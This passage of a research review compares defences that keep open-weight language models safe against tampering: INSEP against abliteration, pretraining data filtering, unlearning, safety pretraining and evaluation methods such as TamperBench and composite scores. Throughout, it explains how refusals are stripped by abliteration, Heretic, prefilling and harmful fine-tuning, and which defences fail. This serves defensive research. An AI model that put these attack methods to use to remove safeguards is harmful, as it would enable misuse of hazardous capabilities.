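All of this training is done at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could search the last five tokens as well as every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the highest harm score against INSEP was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150. If an attacker searched further back, the developer would have to defend more positions.

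INSEP's effectiveness also depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the harm score after standard abliteration from 0.720 to 0.318, still about six times the score with INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B.

Brugere and colleagues name several attacks they haven't ruled out. In their tests, attackers remeasured the defended model but computed the refusal direction with fixed formulas, rather than searching for the direction that best stops the model from refusing, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for undefended models. INSEP trains against differences in averages, which an optimised search doesn't need.

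Refusal may also depend on several directions. INSEP lowers separability along one direction at a time and relies on repeated steps to handle the others. The researchers suggest reducing several together but haven't tried it. Averaged over eight models, INSEP's highest harm score was 0.113, from an attack that removes a whole set of local directions. That score is still low, but it is consistent with their concern that refusal depends on more than one direction.

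The defence may also be vulnerable to non-linear attacks, because a classifier that can draw curved boundaries still separated the two groups in the defended Llama model almost perfectly. The researchers know of no attack that turns such a boundary into a permanent weight edit, but they expect one. The prompts that their attackers used to estimate directions also came largely from the same sources as INSEP's training prompts. One check with different prompts gave a low harm score of 0.033, which is encouraging, but it covered only Llama-3.2-1B.

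INSEP doesn't protect against harmful fine-tuning, because someone who retrains the model doesn't need to know where the refusal signal is. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

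## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Most of the defences described so far protect refusals. A model that never learned dangerous knowledge depends much less on refusals, because removing them can't expose that knowledge.

Developers can filter the pretraining data, the large body of text a model first learns from, so that the model is never trained on the dangerous material. They can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. A related approach, safety pretraining, mixes examples of safe behaviour into the pretraining data, but it mainly changes the model's behaviour and removes less of its knowledge. The evidence is strongest for filtering.

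### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on hazard-related biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage.
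2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers hazard-related.

Because the quick word search clears most documents, the whole filter adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The "strong" version skips the classifier and deletes every document the word search catches. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase with more scientific text. The "weak" version filters the pretraining documents in the same way but uses both stages in the final phase, where it removes 4.96%.

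O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Model | Hazard-related questions, options shown | Hazard-related questions, options hidden | MMLU |
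|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the strong filter, the model did no better than guessing when the options were hidden. General ability hardly changed. The average over four general tests was 56.05% without filtering, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from one reading test, so differences of this size are probably noise.

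The unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable either. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.6% on the questions with options shown. A filter for a current model would have more knowledge to keep out, and these results don't show that it would work equally well.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers for 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as in the main tests of TAR. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

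One of those safeguards was Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

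The longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which many attackers could afford. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers in the hazard-related set came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker might assemble a cruder collection for far less. The attacks used only one learning rate, although several earlier defences held at some rates and failed at others.

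### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning is appealing because developers can apply it to an existing model. But training can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

A model with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let $k$ be the strength of a piece of dangerous knowledge and $g$ how readily it reaches the model's answers, so that the model gives the dangerous answer with strength $gk$. At the start, $k = 5$ and $g = 1$. The developer trains the model to minimise $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(gk)^2$, and the slopes are

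$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = gk^2 = 25, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = g^2k = 5.$$

Training therefore changes $g$ five times as fast as $k$. If the steps are very small, $k^2 - g^2$ stays at 24, and training ends with $g = 0$ and $k = \sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$. The model no longer gives the dangerous answer but keeps 98% of the knowledge. An attacker only has to raise $g$ again, perhaps with harmless training data. In a filtered model, $k$ starts near zero, so the attacker has to supply the facts.

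Real models are far more complicated, but the experiments are consistent with this picture. Circuit Breaking failed after fine-tuning on harmless text, much as TAR did in Qi and colleagues' tests. Casper and colleagues know of no unlearning or tamper-resistance method that has withstood more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, and many failed within dozens.

Other kinds of test also find knowledge that unlearning has left behind. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten certain pictures. The classifiers could still recognise slightly altered copies of those pictures, even when a model retrained without the originals could not. For language models, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack in which knowledge that seemed to be gone came back whenever the input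 contained a particular trigger.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared unlearning and filtering. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, and filtered out the most medical 20% of the text. They then applied RMU, the older unlearning method, to some of the filtered models. In others, they suppressed medicine during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made medical text less likely, using some of the documents that the filter had removed.

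The attacker fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they found for each model. The table's middle columns show the rise in loss on correct answers to test questions before the attack, where a higher loss means the model gave those answers a lower probability. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents.

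| Largest model | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering and RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the RMU model seemed to have the least medical knowledge, but undoing RMU took only about a fourteenth as many tokens as undoing suppression applied during pretraining. A developer who judged these models by their test scores at release would have picked the RMU model, even though its protection was easier to remove than suppression during pretraining.

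The 0.10 million tokens in the first row is about 3,000 times less than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but this is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. The first measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which may improve with very little text as the model picks up their vocabulary and phrasing. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. The models also differed in size and in the field removed. Still, the gap shows how much a claim about resistance depends on what counts as a successful attack.

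Suppression became more effective as the models grew. The attacker needed three times as many tokens to undo suppression as to undo filtering alone in the smallest model (113 million parameters), and 20 times as many in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is perhaps the length of a few hundred research papers. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model large enough to be dangerous.

More training against a topic doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents full of false biology to the final phase of training, hoping to teach the models wrong facts. This often raised their filtered models' scores on hazard-related questions, possibly because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

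### Teaching safe behaviour from the start

Safety pretraining is meant to make safe behaviour part of the model before the usual safety training begins. In 2025, Maini and colleagues released a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models based on SmolLM2. In the training data, they removed unsafe text, rewrote some of it as educational or cautionary material, tagged text as harmful or safe, and added conversations in which a harmful request is refused.

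In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models and four ordinary open ones. They tested the original and abliterated versions of each model, 20 systems in all, and gave every system 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after abliteration |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Fell |
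| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell on many prompts, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, with tags | Stayed high, with only a small change |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusals | Fell less than without the refusals |
| All of these ingredients | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The model that refused harmful prompts most often before the attack was among those that abliteration weakened, so its original refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it would resist. Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining ingredients spreads safety over many features of the model, which makes it harder to remove with one edit, but they didn't measure this spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile. Their series can't show that, because none of the six models was trained on refusals without the filtering and rewriting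 as well.

A more serious problem is that, according to their description, Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the refusal direction. This cancels the difference between the groups' averages, which abliteration uses, so the direction they deleted may have been only loosely related to refusal. Their attack removed none of Qwen3-14B's refusals, although Heretic had removed most refusals from smaller Qwen3 models. The models with tags may have resisted the attack because it was weak, and only repeating the test with the standard method would settle this.

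The sample was also small. With 50 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the study gives no error bars.

Tests with other attacks, including those in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, are less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues compared a filtered model from the same series with its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. A developer can reasonably use safety pretraining to improve a model's ordinary behaviour, but shouldn't yet count on it against someone who has the weights.

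### Knowledge that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazard-related papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the input. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Someone who connects a filtered model to a web search or a folder of papers can therefore supply some of the information that filtering removed.

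Circuit Breaking helped here, because models treated with it often failed to use the abstract even when it contained the answer. But when the researchers combined the abstracts with harmful fine-tuning, every defence failed, including filtering and Circuit Breaking together. Casper and colleagues list how to resist this combined attack as an unsolved problem.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person can then find it without the model. This argument is fair for isolated facts but weaker for a long project, where a model could also explain the papers, connect them and help when something goes wrong.

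However, the test questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so good scores show that a filtered model can read a short text, not that it can do expert work. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using information in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, developers should test filtered models with documents and search tools attached, and assume that a capable attacker will use them.

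### Where filtering works

Filtering depends on finding the text that teaches dangerous knowledge. This is feasible for technical biology, because the facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering did well in their study but poorly in studies that tried to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Neither behaviour requires particular facts, and a model can learn both from almost any text.

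By the same reasoning, filtering is a poor way to keep a model from learning persuasion. Models can learn it from letters, speeches, advertisements and ordinary arguments, and a model trained without these would hardly be able to write. Filtering is also difficult for programming, because repairing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

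Filtering doesn't always work within science either. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which it did not work for narrower scientific topics, and another that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it. Larger models might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, though the evidence so far is mildly encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering weakened the unwanted ability more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

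Filtering is worth using even if it covers only some dangers. A developer can filter out hazardous biology and rely on trained refusals for fraud or harassment. A determined attacker will probably get past those refusals, but the possible harm from each success is smaller.

### Deciding before training

A developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining begins. Casper and colleagues point out that a faulty filter may show up only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it could mean starting again. A mistake can therefore cost much more than the filter itself. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models are small by current standards.

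Trying the filter on small models first reduces this risk, though these tests may not show what a large model could learn from the same text. The developer also has to foresee the danger. If the developer discovers only after release that a field is hazardous, the model has already been trained on text from that field.

None of this helps a company that builds on somebody else's open model. It could try distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, using only filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues that did this with models of up to 500 million parameters and found that it kept the removed abilities suppressed better than ordinary unlearning methods did. But the company would have to pay to train a new model, and anyone could still download the old one.

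### What legitimate users lose

Vaccine researchers need much of the biology that a filter removes. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* includes general terms such as "bioinformatics", "interferon response" and "microcephaly". It caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. More than a third of that test set was hazard-related, a far higher share than in ordinary web text, so most of the 8.42% that the strong filter deleted was probably harmless.

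General tests don't measure this loss of ability well, since a model can keep its MMLU score and still be worse at virology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 on general questions.

More precise filters should reduce the damage. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model learned back to its training text, scored individual tokens by how much they contributed to performance on biosecurity questions. Removing tokens chosen by these scores raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003. A developer could use such scores to delete a few sentences of a paper and keep the rest.

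*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless science share too many words and concepts for the hazardous material to be removed cleanly. It proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker before them, so that the model learns to treat them differently and refuses more selectively. This may suit a hosted service, but an open-weight model would still contain the knowledge, and protecting it would again depend on behaviour that an attacker can try to remove.

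A developer could instead keep two versions of the model, a filtered one for public release and a full one on its own servers for researchers whose identities it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider gives a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking. The vaccine researchers would then get their answers through the provider, but lose the privacy and independence of running the model themselves.

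## Testing a defended model

A developer who has added one of these defences to a model still has to find out whether it works there. Published results are a poor guide, since TAR, SEAM and ReFAT all did worse when other researchers tested them. A sound test has six steps:

1. State what the attacker has and can change.
2. Include attacks from several families.
3. Let the attacker try many variants of each attack and keep the best.
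4. Repeat both the defence and the attacks with different random seeds.
5. Measure how useful the model is as well as how harmful.
6. Report the worst result beside the average.

The fullest test of defences against abliteration is the comparison Brugere and colleagues ran to evaluate INSEP, their method of making harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. They applied seven defences to eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each defended model in five ways.

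### Stating what the attacker can do

In this comparison, the attacker has the defended model's weights, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time. The attacker chooses where in the model to remove the refusal signal, and how much to remove. The developer applies the defence once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. Nobody retrains the model, so the ranking does not measure how well the defences resist retraining.

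For most open-weight models, the statement should add that the attacker can delete the safety prompt. If the developer filtered the training data, it should also specify whether the attacker can give the model documents or a search tool, because O'Brien and colleagues found that such access restores some of what filtering removes.

### Covering several families of attack

The main types of attack to test are prompt attacks, prefilling, edits that remove refusal directions, disturbances to the activations while the model runs, and fine-tuning. The test should also include fine-tuning on harmless data, since it can weaken safeguards by accident.

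Brugere and colleagues attacked the models with prefilling and four kinds of abliteration: the standard edit, a version that allows for the model's usual activation on harmless requests, one that removes a set of local directions, and the automated tool Heretic. The table shows harm scores for five of the eight systems, averaged over the models. A score of 0 means the attacked model gave no harmful help. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations.

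| System | Standard edit | Edit with allowance | Several directions | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Circuit Breaking | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 |

Testing LAT only with prefilling would make it look almost perfect, but Heretic achieved about half of the maximum possible success against it. ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse when the refusal signal is missing, did worse than no defence against four of the five attacks.

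The best attack on an undefended model may not be the best one on a defended model. Heretic was the most harmful attack on all eight undefended models, but removing several directions was the most harmful on four of the eight when they were defended with INSEP. Heretic looks for the best edit based on a difference between averages, which INSEP makes nearly useless.

The comparison covered each attack separately. Developers should also test combinations, because Kuo and colleagues found that prefilling and abliteration together could do much more damage than either alone.

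### Letting the attacker choose

A test with one fixed setting underestimates the risk, because an attacker can make an edit, look at the result and try again. For three of the four kinds of abliteration, Brugere and colleagues tried the candidate layers in turn and kept the one that removed the most refusals while disturbing harmless answers the least. Heretic searched more widely and took 4 to 21 times as long as the standard edit, but the extra time is a small obstacle to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

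*TamperBench* applied the same principle to fine-tuning. For nearly every pairing of attack and model, it made 40 attempts with different training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search picked a copy of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

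### Repeating the defence as well as the attack

Results also depend on chance. Qi and colleagues showed that shuffling an attacker's training examples could turn a failed attack on TAR into a successful one. Retraining the defence can change the result just as much.

Brugere and colleagues applied each defence to each model three times, with different random seeds. They ran three of the attacks on every defended copy with three different samples of prompts, which gives nine measurements per attack. Heretic and prefilling add three measurements each, for a total of 33 per defence and model.

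The repeats mattered most for AMRA, which moves the refusal signal into random directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, its overall score (on a scale from 0 to 1, explained below) averaged 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 across the three copies. A developer who applied AMRA once and tested only that copy could have badly misjudged how well it works. INSEP's standard error on the same model was 0.016.

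Repeated training shows how reliable a defence method is. But the developer will release one particular model file, so that file needs its own tests, with many attack seeds.

### Why counting refusals misleads

Many studies decide whether a model refused by searching its answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The version that Brugere and colleagues examined looks for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. This method takes little compute, but it counts an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. It also misses refusals that use unfamiliar words or come late in the answer, and counts them as compliance. It would probably often miss Abu Shairah and colleagues' extended refusals, which start with an overview of the topic.

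The researchers compared the keyword search with a language model that read each answer and judged whether it was a refusal. They used 500 harmful prompts and two defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one with INSEP and one with ART, which trains a model against abliterated copies of itself.

For ART, the keyword search found 8 refusals and the judge found 186. The two disagreed on 180 answers, and a manual check agreed with the judge on 173 of them. Most of these were evasive replies in which the model claimed not to understand the question. To test whether the model would help if the user persisted, the researchers followed up 163 evasive replies by asking the model to continue or by repeating the request. None of the new answers was harmful, and in 159 cases the model repeated itself word for word.

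For INSEP, the two methods disagreed on 54 answers, and this time the keyword search was right about 41 of them. In 37 cases, the model gave harmful instructions but the judge classified the answer as a refusal. In one of these answers, the model offered a step-by-step guide to stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, warned about the possible consequences, and then gave the steps.

So the keyword search greatly understated ART's safety, and the judge somewhat overstated INSEP's. The manual check covered only the answers on which the two methods disagreed, but many of the 313 that both counted as compliance were probably harmless too, since ART's harm score on this model never rose above 0.07 in the main tests.

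On harmless questions, the keyword search has the opposite bias, because it counts evasive replies as helpful answers and so hides over-refusal.

The problem also partly affects the comparison. The attackers used the keyword search to choose their layer, and that search would have counted an evasive model as a successful edit. Some attacks on ART may therefore not have used the most harmful edit available.

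Brugere and colleagues scored harm with StrongREJECT, a separate classifier that rates how far an answer helps with a forbidden request. This is better than counting refusals, but scores from different versions of StrongREJECT aren't interchangeable. In *TamperBench*, the average harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks was 0.85 when a language model scored the answers using the StrongREJECT rubric, and 0.76 when a small classifier trained to imitate those ratings scored them. A developer should use the same version to compare defences, and read a sample of the answers.

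### Measuring usefulness

A model that produces gibberish or refuses everything gets a low harm score. Brugere and colleagues therefore measured the defended models' coherence (the share of replies that are well-formed text), directness (the share that address the question) and over-refusal (refusal of harmless questions that sound risky). They also gave each model the MMLU knowledge test.

Testing Qwen3-14B on MMLU alone would have missed serious damage. AMRA lowered the model's MMLU score only from 79.8% to 77.9%, but just 65.9% of its replies addressed the question. A model can still pick the right option out of four when it can no longer write a proper answer.

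Multiple-choice tests can also make damage look worse than it is. The published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro in *TamperBench*, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its answers, it didn't give an option's letter, typically writing out the option's text instead, which the scoring program couldn't recognise as correct. When a language model graded the answers, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was real.

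The usefulness of the *attacked* model also matters because it limits how much harm the model can do. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The small model refused about as rarely as the larger one (12% of the time, against 10%), but it scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Developers should therefore compare a defended model with the undefended version of the same model, so that they don't mistake lower capability for resistance.

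### Combining harm and usefulness

Brugere and colleagues combine these measurements in one score:

$$\text{composite} = (1 - \bar h)\times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average harm over the five attacks and $\text{MMLU}_0$ is the undefended model's MMLU score. The middle factor uses only the weakest of the three properties, so a very low refusal rate on harmless questions can't offset broken sentences. The last factor never exceeds 1, so a defence gets no credit for raising the MMLU score.

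On Qwen2.5-7B, the results for INSEP, AMRA and the undefended model are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{INSEP:}\quad & 0.925 \times 0.936 \times 1 = 0.87,\\
\text{AMRA:}\quad & 0.937 \times 0.527 \times 0.848 = 0.42,\\
\text{undefended:}\quad & 0.496 \times 0.949 \times 1 = 0.47.
\end{aligned}$$

AMRA gives this model the lowest average harm of the seven defences, but it ranks below using no defence because nearly half of the defended model's replies don't answer the question.

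A single score depends on a judgement about what matters, which readers can't see from the score alone. This formula treats halving the share of usable replies as being as bad as halving the safety factor. That may suit a general assistant, but a developer worried about a model helping with weapons might accept a much less useful model for greater safety. Evaluators should therefore always report the separate measurements alongside the composite score.

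### The worst case beside the average

An average over attacks shows how broad a defence is. But an attacker will use whichever attack works best, so Brugere and colleagues also calculated the composite using the highest harm score instead of the average. The two versions give quite different rankings for Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, "weakest property" is the middle factor in the formula.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Average harm | Highest harm | Weakest property | Composite, average | Composite, worst case |
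|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.936 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
| Undefended | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| Circuit Breaking | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

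When models are ranked by their worst case instead of their average, AMRA rises from below the undefended model to second place. The average favours the undefended model because it includes attacks that the model withstands but nobody would choose. Prefilling had little effect on ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, with a harm score of 0.101, but an attacker who can reach 0.847 with Heretic has no reason to use prefilling. LAT falls from above the undefended model to below it in the worst-case ranking.

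Neither column gives a developer a reason to release the AMRA version, because its replies are equally broken in both. The worst-case score better measures what a hostile user can achieve, but only the separate usefulness figures show whether anyone else would want the model.

The next table gives the average of each composite over eight models, and the number of models on which each defence scored below the undefended version. AMRA's figures cover seven models, because its edit doesn't work with the way Phi-4 stores its attention weights.

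| System | Composite, average | Composite, worst case | Models below undefended, average | Models below undefended, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit Breaking | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 | 2 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 | 1 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 | 3 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 | 3 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 | | |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 | 1 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 | 2 |

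INSEP ranks first whether the composite score uses average or highest harm, and it loses only 7% of its score between the two versions, while LAT loses 58%. With average harm, every defence except INSEP scores below the undefended model on at least two models. ReFAT scores below it on five models with average harm but on only one with highest harm, so its poor result depends heavily on the averaging.

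A broken model can still score well on the composite. On Mistral-7B, Circuit Breaking has the best worst-case score, 0.581 against INSEP's 0.559, although at least 38% of its replies were incoherent. INSEP also made Phi-4 refuse more of the harmless test questions, 21.7% compared with 10.3% for the undefended model.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP, the winning defence, as well as the scoring formula and the test. Several of their choices could have helped INSEP, though this doesn't make the ranking wrong. ReFAT, ART and AMRA have no public code, so they rebuilt all three from the papers, and any mistake would count against those methods. They ran ART by itself, although Kuo and colleagues had proposed it as an addition to other defences, and they trained a small set of added weights, whereas the original method trains the whole model.

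INSEP also trains the model to refuse after a prefilled opening, which could explain its lead, since prefilling is one of the five attacks. But when the researchers recalculated the scores without that attack, INSEP still led with 0.789, followed by ART with 0.540. Adding a similar training term to ReFAT lowered its harm score under prefilling on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.532 to 0.199, so this part of INSEP could be used in other methods too.

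The other defences might also have done better with different settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tried about 100 configurations each for five of the seven methods. The best configurations raised Circuit Breaking's score from 0.459 to 0.763 and AMRA's from 0.416 to 0.743. Both were still below INSEP's ordinary result, but by much less.

To save time, the search that led to the improved Circuit Breaking model measured harm with only two attacks, and standard abliteration wasn't one of them. The model's harm score was below 0.04 under four attacks but 0.824 under standard abliteration. By the formula above, its worst-case composite would be about 0.16, compared with an average composite of 0.763. A developer who tunes a defence should therefore keep some attacks out of the tuning and use them only for the final test.

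Gaps in INSEP's tests also weaken the ranking. Most of the attackers used prompts similar to INSEP's training data, and none adapted the attack to the defence. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the larger open models, which matter most for serious misuse.

### Fine-tuning, which nearly every defence fails

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of the ranking because it didn't distinguish between the defences. On Llama-3.2-1B, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727 after 100 steps of fine-tuning, and INSEP had 0.717. All seven defences ended within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did worse than it, including Booster, which its developers built to resist harmful fine-tuning.

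A test that every method fails is no use for ranking methods, but it is very important for anyone deciding whether a model is protected. INSEP's worst-case composite on this model is 0.78. If fine-tuning counted as one of the attacks, it would be

$$(1 - 0.717)\times 0.913 \times 1 = 0.26,$$

compared with 0.16 for the undefended model. Most of INSEP's advantage would be gone.

*TamperBench* fills this gap with a main test of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them using only harmless data. The ninth optimises the input vectors while the model runs. None is abliteration, so the suite complements the INSEP comparison but can't replace it.

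All 21 models failed, with at least one attack raising each model's harm score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a type of harmful fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with requests framed in a particular way. Fine-tuning on harmless text also made models more harmful, though less so.

Five of the 21 were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences, including ReFAT, Circuit Breaking, LAT and TAR. Only TAR, the model with the very low MMLU-Pro score, lowered the highest harm score much (by 0.12). The researchers also trained seven defences into each of three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of these defences, including Booster, left average harm after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

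Larger models were no safer in a smaller follow-up test. Harmful fine-tuning took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The defences did better against a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in this experiment scored below 0.82. A developer could reasonably use such a defence to protect customers whose data contain a few bad examples, provided that it works on the developer's model. But a claim based on the mild attack shouldn't appear in an assessment of deliberate misuse.

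### Scoring the whole attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure it every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning, because a model that holds out for 400 steps costs an attacker more than one that fails after 50, even if both end up the same. At each step $t$ they multiply safety by capability, then add up the results:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

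Safety is the share of WMDP questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The attacks are meant to restore dangerous knowledge, so the score does not measure refusals. The published values are all below 1, which suggests they are averages over the run.

In an invented example, two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.35 when the defence fails. The product falls from 0.45 to 0.21. If the first model fails at step 400, its average is

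$$\frac{400\times 0.45 + 100\times 0.21}{500} = 0.40.$$

If the second fails at step 50, its average is 0.23. A test at the end of the attack would give both models 0.21.

Dahlgren and Muhamed scored 11 models. Phi-3-mini, a small model with no added defence, came first with 0.358. They suggest that its synthetic training data may explain this, which would fit the evidence on filtering, but they didn't test the idea. LAT scored 0.321, the undefended Llama model 0.316 and Circuit Breaking 0.297. LAT's lead over the undefended model is too small to show that it helped. Changing the number of examples in each training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that lead. The two models were also different versions, since the undefended model was Llama 3.1 and LAT was applied to Llama 3. The general tests and the WMDP test used only 100 questions each.

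TAR came last with 0.145, or 0.161 according to the paper's text. Its safety was very high, at 0.917, but its capability was only 0.144. Guessing at random on questions with four options would give a safety of about 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a score of about 0.19. TAR scored lower, so it probably often failed to give an answer the software could read, much as it did in *TamperBench*.

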